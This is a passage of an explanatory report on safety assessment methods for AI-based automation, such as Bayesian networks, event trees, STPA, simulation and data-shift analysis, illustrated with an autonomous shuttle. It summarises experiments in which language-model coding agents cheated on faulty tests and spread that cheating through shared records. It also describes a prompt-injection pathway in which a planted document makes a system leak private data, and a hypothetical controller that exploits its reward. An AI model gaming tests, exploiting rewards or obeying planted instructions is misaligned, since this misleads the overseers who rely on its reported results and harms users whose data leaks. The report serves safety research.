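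### What a prior adds

Bayesian methods let a team combine test results with its existing beliefs. The team starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how likely it thinks each possible miss rate is, and updates it after each test. With a flat prior, which treats every miss rate as equally likely, 29,955 clean encounters are enough to make the team 95 percent sure that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is one fewer than in the earlier calculation, but the 95 percent is now the probability that the miss rate is below that limit.

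The reduction in testing comes from a more informative prior. Suppose the team judges that its experience with similar camera models is equivalent to 20,000 clean encounters. It needs only 9,955 more, but two-thirds of the evidence comes from other models, and the calculation assumes that the new one is equally good in the same conditions. If the earlier encounters took place in a simulator where nobody wears dark clothes, the result doesn't account for dark clothes either. The team should check how much the answer depends on its judgement. If the experience is equivalent to only 2,000 encounters, the team needs 27,955 more.

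Delseny and colleagues note that the Bayesian approach can extend a component's failure rate from a familiar context to a new one. This suits the shuttle's brakes, because they have a record on airport vehicles and engineers can largely predict how they will behave in a new yard. The approach suits the camera model less well because, according to Dong and colleagues, good priors are hard to obtain for learned components, where small input changes can alter the output and the range of possible inputs is large.

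### Event trees and Bayesian networks

A miss does not always lead to a collision, so even a well-tested miss rate is not a collision rate. An event tree begins with an initiating event and branches at each point where something can go right or wrong, whereas a fault tree works back from the accident. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale use of both methods was a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

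Suppose people step into the shuttle's path 10,000 times a year. The camera model misses 0.57 percent of them, which leaves 57. A second sensor misses 2.9 percent of people, which leaves 1.65 whom both miss. If one in ten of these people fails to get out of the way, the shuttle hits somebody 0.165 times a year, or about once every six years.

The 2.9 percent is the mistake here. The tree needs the second sensor's miss rate for people whom the camera model has already missed, and many of those people are standing in the rain. A Bayesian network makes such dependencies explicit. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. In this case arrows run from "rain" to both sensors:

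| | Share of encounters | Camera model misses | Second sensor misses | Both miss, as a share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 10% | 3% | 20% | 0.0600% |
| Dry | 90% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.0027% |
| **All** | 100% | 0.57% | 2.9% | **0.0627%** |

Both sensors miss the same person nearly four times as often as in the event tree, so the estimate becomes one collision in about 19 months. The team can also use the network to reason from a failure back to its likely cause. If they learn that both sensors missed somebody, the probability that it was raining rises from 10 to 96 percent.

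A network needs many more numbers than a simple tree. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues also point out that standard networks cannot contain loops. For example, workers may become careless because the shuttle has always stopped. Their carelessness makes encounters more frequent, and this changes how the shuttle performs. They say most current AI risk models avoid the extra numbers by assuming independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

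### Asking experts

At TRL 4 the team may have no measurements for half of these entries. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining judgements. A facilitator might ask several sensor engineers separately for low, central and high estimates of how often the second sensor misses people in the rain. The engineers then compare their reasons, revise their estimates and combine them into a distribution.

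At a workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues, 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed three sources of such estimates. Subject experts give the most valid answers, but few also understand how AI systems behave. Skilled general forecasters might replace them in some tasks, though it is unclear whether they could do so for highly technical questions. Language models prompted to act as experts are cheap and can give consistent, plausible answers, but some participants worried that nobody had shown those answers to be accurate. If the system under assessment is also a language model, the model producing the estimates may share its blind spots.

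None of these sources removes the need for data. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier results to calibrate on. For example, an engineer who has watched the sensor operate in a car wash can better judge how it will perform in rain than one who has only read its specifications.

### Probabilistic risk assessment adapted to AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers combine hazard identification, event sequences and failure probabilities in a procedure called probabilistic risk assessment. It works best when engineers know how a system's parts can fail and have data on how often those failures happen. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it to general-purpose AI systems, for which engineers usually have neither that knowledge nor that data.

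The hazard search begins with aspects of the system, grouped into capabilities, knowledge of particular fields, "affordances" such as internet access, and the areas of life where harm could occur. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and consider what harm becomes possible. This includes harm from incompetence and harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wants. They also examine pairs of aspects because, for example, detailed knowledge of software flaws is more dangerous in a system that can also reach other computers.

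Assessors then trace risk pathways, either forwards from an aspect to a harm or backwards from a harm to its sources. In one example, an AI system can add outside documents to its store of information, and an attacker plants one that contains hidden instructions. The system retrieves the document while answering a routine question and forwards private data to the attacker.

Finally, assessors use reference examples to place the likelihood and severity of each pathway in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They record the evidence, assumptions and uncertainty at each step, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands still depend on judgement, so two teams could rate the same pathway differently, but a reviewer can use the written reasons to find the step where they disagree.

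Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a system with thousands of possible uses. The shuttle has one use and a fixed route, so its developers would gain more from detailed work on a few pathways than from such a wide search. They could still borrow the practice of recording the reasons for each number.

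### Two ways to model AI risk

Jackson and colleagues compare two recent proposals for quantifying risks from advanced AI, both developed mainly for cyberattack risks. Murray and colleagues proposed a scenario-based approach in 2025, and Jackson and other colleagues proposed a Bayesian network approach in 2026.

| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Selected scenarios, each divided into steps | Factors that together determine whether a risk crosses a set threshold |
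| Main inputs | Past data for the baseline; benchmark scores and expert estimates for the effect of AI | Conditional probabilities for each factor, including defences |
| Result | A range for expected yearly damage | A probability of crossing the threshold |
| Suited to | Finding the step where a safeguard would help most | Triggering a decision, such as pausing deployment |
| Weakness | Leaves out scenarios that nobody selected | Cannot show feedback directly; needs many probabilities |

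The scenario-based approach handles uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each step from the range the experts gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of results.

The comparison describes how the approaches are built but doesn't run both on the same threat, and developers of each helped write it, so it gives no reason to expect one to be more accurate. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models because different decisions need different ones. They also regard risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases, not as a replacement for them.

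Neither approach can yet be tested in the usual way, by comparing its predictions with what happened, because the catastrophes in question have not occurred. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead, for example by comparing its estimate of how much an AI system helps a novice hacker with the result of a controlled trial. The shuttle's developers are in a better position because they can stage encounters with a dummy in the rain.

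### Whether early numbers give false precision

Many of the workshop participants doubted that detailed models are worthwhile when the data are poor. A result such as "0.627 collisions a year" looks like a measurement, but changing one guess could double it. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy because it makes the result depend on more assumptions that have little support.

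They reply that a decision often needs only a ranking. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of two safeguards. Ranges show how uncertain each result is. The team can also run a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see which guesses matter.

The shuttle's figures support both sides. Suppose people step into its path between 2,000 and 50,000 times a year, and 5 to 50 percent of the people both sensors miss fail to get out of the way. Suppose also that the second sensor misses 5 to 60 percent of people in the rain and 0.5 to 5 percent in dry weather. The estimate then runs from one collision in about 60 years to nearly one a week, a range too wide to justify either approving or rejecting the shuttle.

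Suppose the team wants to choose between adding the second sensor and not running the shuttle in the rain. The number of encounters and people's ability to jump aside multiply both results equally, so they don't affect the ranking. If the shuttle doesn't run in the rain and has no second sensor, it would fail to detect people in 0.27 percent of the original encounters. With the second sensor and trips in all weather, the figure is between 0.016 and 0.19 percent. The second sensor is better throughout that range, even though the collision rate is almost unknown.

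This ranking covers only the accidents in the model. The network does not include crouching workers, so the ranking would not count the benefit of a bumper-height sensor that protects them. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about AI risk models in general. Because these models leave out scenarios, many in effect give a lower bound on risk, which can help to compare safeguards but is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

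The ranking also assumes that the camera model's 3 percent miss rate in the rain is correct. If that rate could be as high as 10 percent, the result with the second sensor could reach 0.61 percent, and staying in the garage might be better. The ranking changes if both sensors miss the same person in more than about 2.6 percent of encounters in the rain. To rule that out at 95 percent confidence, the team needs 114 independent encounters in representative rain, with at least one sensor detecting the person every time. If both sensors miss the person in 0.6 percent of encounters, as the central estimates imply, the team has about an even chance of getting that result. The 114 encounters would take a few wet days of testing, compared with 125 working days for the bound of 1 in 10,000.

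## Emergent behaviour: can a method find what nobody specified?

The shuttle's developers can plan 114 encounters in the rain because somebody thought of rain, but they can't plan a test for behaviour that nobody has imagined. Such behaviour can come from the interaction of parts or from training. People call both "emergence", but a method that finds one may not find the other.

### Emergence from interaction and emergence from training

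In the systems engineering sense used by Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016) in *Emergent Behaviour*, a behaviour is emergent if it results from interactions between a system's elements and no element has it alone. Suppose the shuttle stops for a worker, who starts to cross the road. A lorry driver behind the shuttle sees only a stationary vehicle, overtakes it and hits her. The shuttle worked correctly and both people acted on what they could see, so an assessor who examined only the shuttle would miss the hazard.

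In machine learning, "emergence" usually refers to something a model acquires in training without anybody building it in. Often this is a useful ability of a large language model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) examines claims that such abilities are emergent against the concept of emergence in complexity science. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also covers harmful behaviour, such as deception. A safety assessor is mainly concerned with behaviour the designers did not intend. If everyone in the shuttle's training images wears a yellow vest, the camera model may learn to detect vests instead of people. A controller that learns by trial and error may exploit a flaw in its reward. For instance, if it loses points whenever the camera detects somebody nearby, it could learn to approach people from an angle the camera doesn't cover.

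### Engines that shut down although nothing had failed

ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies* (2026), a guide from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes a case of emergence from interaction shared by an engine manufacturer. The engines had a system to protect against dangerous situations, such as one engine sticking at full forward thrust while the other is in full reverse during a rejected take-off. On two landings, two years apart and with different engines, this system shut down both engines while the aircraft was slowing on the runway, and the crews could not restart them. The investigation found no failed part and no breach of procedure by the pilots, and the engines had passed their flight tests and certification.

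Shortly before the engines entered airline service, analysts had reviewed the protection system using a systems approach. They identified a few dozen failure scenarios that nobody had considered during development and certification, as well as flawed or missing requirements. ICAO uses the case to argue for such approaches but does not state whether the double shutdown was among those scenarios. Either the review identified the problem and nobody corrected it in time, or the systems approach also failed to reveal it.

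### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are language models that can use tools. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to bypass tests or write special code for the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if its code broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer only for that test's input.

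Some agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
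| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The case combines both kinds of emergence. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the tendency to cheat was already there after training, and the shared record brought it out.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this behaviour. That is true of the ordinary solo test, but adding one sentence from the real working conditions would have revealed part of the problem. When lone agents were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

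Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. It stayed at 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In one experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. But in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages are not estimates for other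 models or other work.

### What each method would have found

Analysts using the methods from the earlier sections would have asked different questions about these two systems:

| Method | Question about the engines | Question about the agents | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP | What if the protection system shuts down an engine needlessly? | What if an agent submits wrong code? | TRL 2 to 4 |
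| STPA | In what situations is a shutdown command unsafe? | When is it unsafe to accept a submission? | TRL 2 |
| Safety case | Why should anyone believe that both engines will keep running on landing? | Why should anyone believe that agents in a team will follow the rules? | TRL 4, as a preliminary case |
| Test statistics | How many landings have there been without a needless shutdown? | How many tasks have there been without a cheat? | TRL 4, once a prototype runs |

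**Failure lists.** An FMEA team could have listed needless engine shutdown as a failure, but would probably have looked for a broken sensor or a software error as the cause. A fault tree that treated the engines as independent would have repeated the mistake made with the shuttle's two sensors. If each engine had a 1 in 100,000 chance of shutting down needlessly per landing, the tree would give a 1 in 10 billion chance of both shutting down, even if the same landing conditions triggered both.

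For the coding agents, the row "submits wrong code" would get a reassuring detection score because the tests catch wrong code. But cheating defeats those tests, so the team would need a separate row for it, which they could add only if they had thought of cheating as a possible failure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, raises the same problem for AI components in general, which can fail in such surprising ways that it is hard to trust any failure analysis of them to be complete.

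An analyst using STPA would have considered the shutdown command in various situations, including a normal landing with no broken parts. This is a clear advantage over a failure list, but the analyst would still have had to think of the particular conditions that triggered the protection system.

STPA could also have exposed part of the cheating problem before anyone ran an agent. The automatic check acts as a controller, and labelling a submission "accepted" when it breaks the rules is an unsafe control action. An analyst might then require code to pass hidden tests before it is accepted, as Vaid recommends. But the analyst could not have predicted from the control diagram that a third of agents would cheat after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had probably rejected, because that depends on what the model learned. RL-STPA can reveal such behaviour by testing the trained agent, but only in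 the conditions the team chooses.

**Safety cases.** A reviewer could have recorded the defeater that every test of rule-following used a single agent. This would have been useful if it had led the team to test agents together. But if nobody had raised the doubt, the problem would not have appeared in the safety case.

**Test statistics.** Tests can miss a hazard because it is too rare or because they don't include the conditions that cause it. If the double shutdown occurred once in a million landings, 2,000 test landings would have had only a 0.2 percent chance of including one. For Claude Opus 5.5, 84 clean results would rule out a cheating rate above 3.5 percent at 95 percent confidence if the trials were independent. But most of Vaid's experiments ran 84 agents as six attempts at each of 14 problems. If attempts at the same problem always had the same outcome, there would be only 14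 independent trials and the bound would be 19 percent. Neither bound covers kinds of cheating that the faulty tests didn't encourage.

### Agent-based simulation

Some emergent behaviour follows from the rules of a system's parts, but people can discover it only by watching the parts follow those rules. Blom and colleagues call this weak emergence, a term from the philosopher Mark Bedau, and recommend agent-based simulation to find it. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, including a person or a machine.

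For the shuttle, the developers would write rules for three kinds of agent. The shuttle stops when it detects a person, a worker crosses once the shuttle has stopped, and a lorry driver overtakes a vehicle that has been stationary for a few seconds. The computer then simulates the scene in small time steps and repeats it thousands of times, with random variation in speeds, positions and reaction times. Dividing the number of collisions by the number of runs gives an estimated probability of collision. The developers can also replay each collision to see how it happened. The simulation can produce a collision in which a lorry overtakes the stopped shuttle and hits a worker, even if nobody specified that sequence in advance.

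Bouarfa, Blom and colleagues (2013), in *Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation*, applied this method to an airport runway. In their scenario, the crew of a taxiing aircraft mistakenly start to cross a runway while another aircraft is taking off. Both pilots may notice the conflict, as may the controller, and an alerting system can warn the controller, who then radios the pilots. Bouarfa and colleagues switched each of these four safeguards on and off, which gave 16 combinations, and ran each one a million times. Five of the results were:

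| Safeguards that are active | Collisions per 10,000 mistaken crossings |
|---|---|
| All four | 1.7 |
| All except the alerting system | About 1.9 |
| All except the taxiing pilot | 100 |
| Only the taxiing pilot | 180 |
| None | 950 |

According to Blom and colleagues, analysts using fault trees and event trees had earlier concluded that the alerting system significantly reduced risk. In the simulation, the pilots usually noticed the conflict before the controller could warn them, and when they didn't, the warning often came too late.

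Alerting systems give an airport a valuable backup when people are not watching, so Bouarfa and colleagues' summary that these systems do not really reduce the risk is too broad. With all the other safeguards active, removing the alerts added about 17 collisions to roughly 170 in a million runs, a difference that could be due to chance. But when neither the controller nor the pilot taking off was watching, the alerts reduced the risk by a factor of 46.

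This kind of simulation suits early development because it needs only a concept and some assumed rules. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) suggest that teams might study many interacting agents broadly at low readiness levels and examine particular agents in more detail later. They also tell assessors to vary both failures and ordinary conditions, such as reaction times and sensor errors.

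A computer might have to simulate a billion scenes to produce one collision, so estimating the probability of very rare events requires a shortcut. Blom and colleagues describe a method that divides the path to a collision into stages, continues the simulation from runs that reach each stage, and multiplies the probabilities. If there are three stages, and the chance of reaching each from the one before is 1 in 1,000, the probability of a collision is 1 in a billion.

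Running a simulation more times cannot reveal behaviour that its assumptions exclude. If the shuttle's developers assume that lorries always wait behind it, no lorry will overtake in a million runs. If they represent the camera model as a detector that misses 0.57 percent of people at random, the simulation cannot reveal that the camera model has learned to look for vests. To discover that, they would have to connect the trained model to the simulation and show it people without vests. Vaid's experiments worked in a similar way, since their agents were real models rather than simplified rules.

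Blom and colleagues describe a procedure for assessing how a model differs from reality. Assessors list the differences they know of, including hazards left out of the model, estimate how large or likely each one is, and calculate its effect on the risk. This is good practice, but it leaves out any difference that nobody has noticed.

### Exploratory testing

In exploratory testing, a tester chooses each test based on the last result and looks for surprises instead of checking a fixed requirement. Suppose a tester notices that the shuttle brakes for a vest hanging on a fence. She puts the vest on a traffic cone, and the camera model classifies the cone as a person. Then she asks a colleague to take off his vest, and the model fails to detect him. Within ten minutes she has found a learned shortcut that thousands of images of staff in vests could not reveal. Exploratory testing needs a trained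 model, so it can't be done while the shuttle is only a concept.

A team can search more systematically by varying the conditions over a grid. For their drone, Senczyszyn and colleagues proposed hiding up to half of the sensor's field of view, delaying its data by up to five frames, and adding moving obstacles. But six conditions with five settings each give 15,625 combinations, which would take about 65 working days to test at the earlier pace of one staged encounter every two minutes. A well-chosen set of 25 tests can include every pair of settings from any two conditions, but it covers only 25 of the 125 combinations for any three, so it could easily miss the earlier accident that required a smeared lens, worn tyres and a crowded scene together.

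Exploratory tests don't give a failure rate, because the tester deliberately looks for situations where the model might fail. A search that finds nothing unexpected is also weak evidence of safety. Adelard points out that an AI model's output can change erratically between similar inputs, so correct outputs for two inputs don't guarantee a correct output for an input between them.

When a team cannot predict a model's behaviour, it can try to make every possible output safe. Adelard considers this feasible only for simple outputs or systems with physical limits. A shuttle on a fully fenced track might qualify as far as pedestrians are concerned. In an open yard, a false output of "nobody there" can lead to someone's death, so the team still has to find out when the model makes that error.

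### What would count as evidence

Evidence that a method works in advance would have to come from analysts who do not know the outcome, because an accident is easy to fit into an STPA table or a simulation after it has happened. Researchers could give two groups of teams the original design documents for a system like the aircraft engines, assign each group a different method and allow every team the same amount of time. Judges who do not know which method a team used would then decide whether its list describes the hazard in enough detail to have changed the design. An entry such as "unexpected interaction" would be too vague to count. The researchers should also report the length of each list, since a team that lists a thousand hazards is more likely to include the right one but less likely to act on it.

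To test how well methods find emergence from training, researchers could deliberately train a camera model on people in vests and see which teams discover the shortcut. The trial would need a fair number of teams. With only 10 teams per method, two equally good methods would differ by chance at least as much as 7 successful teams against 3 about 18 percent of the time.

The published comparisons do not meet this standard. In *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013) found that an event tree and an agent-based model produced considerably different accounts of how people and technical systems affected the risk. This shows that the choice of method matters, but not which account is correct.

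ICAO also reports on an aircraft manufacturer that used both conventional and systems approaches to develop a smoke control system. Existing requirements and standard processes covered 19 of the 43 safety constraints. The manufacturer used the systems approach to find another 8 earlier than usual, and found the remaining 16 only through that approach. This is better evidence than the engine case because the manufacturer found the constraints during development. But a constraint is not a confirmed hazard, and ICAO does not describe a second team that spent the same extra effort on conventional methods.

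## Data variability: assessing a system whose future inputs are not yet known

Even if the shuttle always behaves as its developers expect, its surroundings may change unexpectedly. It may snow, the company may add a night shift, or a port may buy the shuttle for a site where everybody wears orange. At TRL 4, the team has to judge how the camera model will handle inputs that the team has not collected, without knowing how often each will occur.

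### Operating domain, coverage and noise

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to work. For the shuttle, it might be the fixed route, in daylight or at dusk, wet or dry, at up to 10 km/h. Developers of self-driving cars usually describe the domain through scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes that aviation engineers describe it through the data a model can receive, with explicit parameters. For the shuttle, these might be ranges of brightness, distance and apparent height. Such a list is harder to write than a scenario, but a team can compare it directly with a dataset.

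Coverage is the extent to which the data represent the domain. Poor coverage is one cause of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets later. The National Academies name two other causes, simulated training data and rare cases that become common. The last of these matters because training tends to reduce the total number of errors by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases. Random noise also causes errors, but it needs a different remedy:

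| Problem | Example on the shuttle | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in coverage | No training image contains snow | Collect images with snow |
| Simulated data | Simulated raindrops never stick to the lens | Collect real images in rain |
| Rare cases become common | A new shift doubles the number of people who cross at dusk | Improve accuracy at dusk |
| Random noise | Grain in a dark image hides a person's outline | Fit a more sensitive camera |

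A learning curve helps to separate noise from lack of data. If accuracy at dusk is still rising as the team adds images of dusk, more of them will help. If accuracy has levelled off, the cause may be the camera, the labels or something the camera cannot see, such as a person behind a lorry. A flat curve for summer images shows that more summer images won't help, but it doesn't show how well the system will work in snow.

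Data variability is hardest to assess early in a project. The shuttle's training images are mostly simulated, and the real ones come from one site and perhaps one season. The team could borrow a public dataset of city streets, but pedestrian detectors can lose accuracy on a new dataset because the city, viewpoint, crowding and how much of each person is hidden all differ, according to *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026). In *OT on the Map* (2026), the similarity of two places' data predicted how well a model would transfer better than the distance between them did, so data from nearby may not be the best to borrow.

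The operational profile is also a guess at this stage. Nobody has ridden the shuttle, and its arrival may change where people walk.

### The same model in different weather

Suppose the team estimated its operational profile by watching the yard in summer, and counts again in November. The camera model's miss rates in each condition are the same as before:

| Condition | Miss rate | Share in summer | Contribution | Share in November | Contribution |
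|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Dusk | 1% | 20% | 0.20% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Rain | 3% | 10% | 0.30% | 30% | 0.90% |
| **All** | | 100% | **0.57%** | 100% | **1.24%** |

In 10,000 encounters, the unchanged model would miss 124 people instead of 57. To keep the overall miss rate at or below 1 percent in November, the team has to reduce the miss rate in rain from 3 to 2.2 percent.

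A team that doesn't trust its profile can instead set an error-rate limit for each condition. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, point out that an overall error rate cannot exceed the rate in the worst condition. If the camera model missed at most 1 percent of people in each of three conditions (clear daylight, dusk and rain), it would miss at most 1 percent under any mix of them. This requires each condition to be the same in use as in the tests. If the team tested in drizzle and there are downpours in November, the 3 percent miss rate measured in rain will be wrong.

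*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows why this distinction matters with a system that answers some user requests and declines others. When 30 percent of requests were outside the system's scope, only 75 percent of its answers were correct. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix of requests raised this to 94 percent, but the system then answered fewer than half of them. When the relation between inputs and correct answers changed instead, reweighting could not help because the old data contained no evidence of the change.

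A condition missing from the table causes a worse problem. Suppose 2 percent of encounters take place in fog, where the model misses 30 percent of people, and the summer shares apply to the rest. The true miss rate is then 0.98 × 0.57 + 0.02 × 30, or about 1.16 percent. The table still gives 0.57 percent, and testing more people in daylight, at dusk and in rain would make the team more confident in that figure without correcting it.

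The team can still limit the risk from conditions missing from its table. If it assumes that the model misses everybody in these conditions, the overall miss rate stays below 1 percent as long as they account for less than about 0.43 percent of encounters. To show this at 95 percent confidence, the team would have to observe about 700 independent encounters in the yard without finding one that the table doesn't cover. This doesn't require a model, so the team could start at TRL 2. It would need to spread the observations over the year, because 700 encounters in July are no evidence about fog in November.

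### Measured losses at new sites

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test in which researchers trained a driving model called SparseDrive only on data from Boston, then tried it in three districts of Singapore. The path error is the distance in metres between the model's planned path and the recorded one, and the collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit something:

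| Place | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The path error was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large in Singapore. The collision rates rose much more steeply, but a rate of 0.01 percent probably comes from very few cases. Letting the model adapt as it drove reduced the gap in path error by only 10 to 36 percent.

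This comparison cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar roads from that of difficult ones, because Holland Village might be hard even for a model trained there. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), which tests models that find shadows in overhead images, avoids this problem by training one model on 450 images from two cities and another on 450 images from a third city, then testing both on the third. Since the amount of training data and the test are the same for both models, the gap between their results measures the effect of place.

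*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, which covers three Dutch hospitals, also compares transferred models with a local one. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 50 percent is no better than chance. Models from another hospital scored 0.3 to 6.8 points below the local model. The loss depended on the direction of transfer. A model from the OLVG hospital did almost as well at Maasstad as Maasstad's own, but Maasstad's model lost 5 points at OLVG, possibly because OLVG's patients include most of the types that Maasstad treats. If so, a camera model trained at a busy, varied site should transfer better to a simple site than the reverse.

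*Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* reports a larger loss. One model for detecting a tear in the aorta fell from an AUROC of 86 percent to 67 percent at an outside hospital, and recovered to only 74 percent after further training on local data. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recounts a 2018 finding that pneumonia detectors performed differently at different hospitals and could exploit features specific to one hospital. Yet only a third of the studies in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, tested their model on outside data.

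These figures show that a good result at one site is weak evidence about performance at another, and that the drop can be anywhere from negligible to severe. They don't predict how much the shuttle's performance would drop at a port. If it does drop, the team should find out whether the model fails only on unfamiliar cases or on familiar ones too. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) does this for hospitals by scoring patients who resemble the development data separately from those who don't.

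### Triggering conditions under ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault, from weaknesses in a vehicle's specification or performance, including those of machine learning. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. The central concept in ISO 21448 is the triggering condition, a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction. In an example from FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

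Applied to the shuttle, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The team looks for weaknesses and the conditions that expose them, considering the planning software, the sensors and brakes, and foreseeable misuse. It might list low sun on wet tarmac, which blinds the camera, and a passenger who hangs a jacket over the lens.
2. It estimates whether the shuttle's response to each condition is acceptable. Driving on at 10 km/h while blinded is not.
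3. It changes the design or restricts the use, for example by making the shuttle stop when much of the image is overexposed.
4. It tests the known scenarios and evaluates the remaining risk from them.
5. It evaluates the risk from hazardous scenarios that it has not yet identified, for example through long trials under varied conditions.

ISO 21448 requires a search for triggering conditions but does not specify how to make it complete. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, writes that no mature method exists for identifying these conditions systematically. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes researchers using STPA, fault trees combined with event trees, and Bayesian networks, so the quality of the search is limited by the hazard analysis it relies on.

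Simulation can extend the search for unknown inputs. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI software that generates layouts with clutter, hidden objects or narrow passages and flags those in which a vehicle's navigation breaks its safety limits. Because the layouts are arrangements of objects on a coordinate grid rather than realistic images, they could reveal a dangerous gap between two parked lorries but not a problem caused by glare.

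After a team names a condition, it still has to test whether its safety targets hold there. Patel and Jung did this for a detector that finds cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The detector rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold in clear weather to keep wrong detections to at most 10 percent of accepted ones, averaged over frames, and then used the same threshold in rain. The share of wrong detections rose from 9 to 17 percent. The AUROC, which here measures how well uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones, rose slightly, from 84.4 to 85.6 percent, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own.

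The evidence for this rise is weaker than the number of frames suggests, because all the rain data came from 24 recordings of about 20 seconds each. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one trial, they could not tell whether the system met the target in rain. For each condition, a limit of 1 percent would require at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, with no wrong detections. Because only 10 percent of encounters naturally occur in rain, the shuttle's team would need about 3,000 encounters to get 299 in rain. The team should therefore record a much larger share of its encounters in rain than would occur naturally, and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate.

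### From conditions to data requirements

The National Academies want developers to write down what data they need before collecting them. A team would divide the operating domain into scenarios and state how much data each learned component needs for each scenario, and how those data must vary. For the shuttle's dusk scenario, the entry might require people of different heights, in different clothes, standing and crouching, at distances from 1 to 15 metres. The team would set lower permitted error rates for scenarios that could cause worse harm. A separate team would set its own requirements for the verification data and collect that data.

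One suggestion is to have several teams write the requirements independently, since close agreement is a sign that the requirements are right. This check is useful, but teams with similar experience could easily miss the same conditions. For example, two teams that work in the same sunny place could both leave out fog.

For training data, however, Adelard recommends including each type of case about as often as the system will meet it. With the summer profile, only a tenth of the shuttle's training images would then show rain, which causes most of its misses. The National Academies would instead adjust the training data to reach the required accuracy in each scenario. This is better for a safety function, and it doesn't depend on a profile that the team can only guess.

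Some of what the National Academies ask for does not exist yet. They call for better tools to specify data requirements and to show along which dimensions a dataset varies too little. They also want public test datasets on which a model must keep risk tolerable across a range of possible scenario mixes. They consider it an open research question whether anyone can put a limit on the distribution shift a system will meet.

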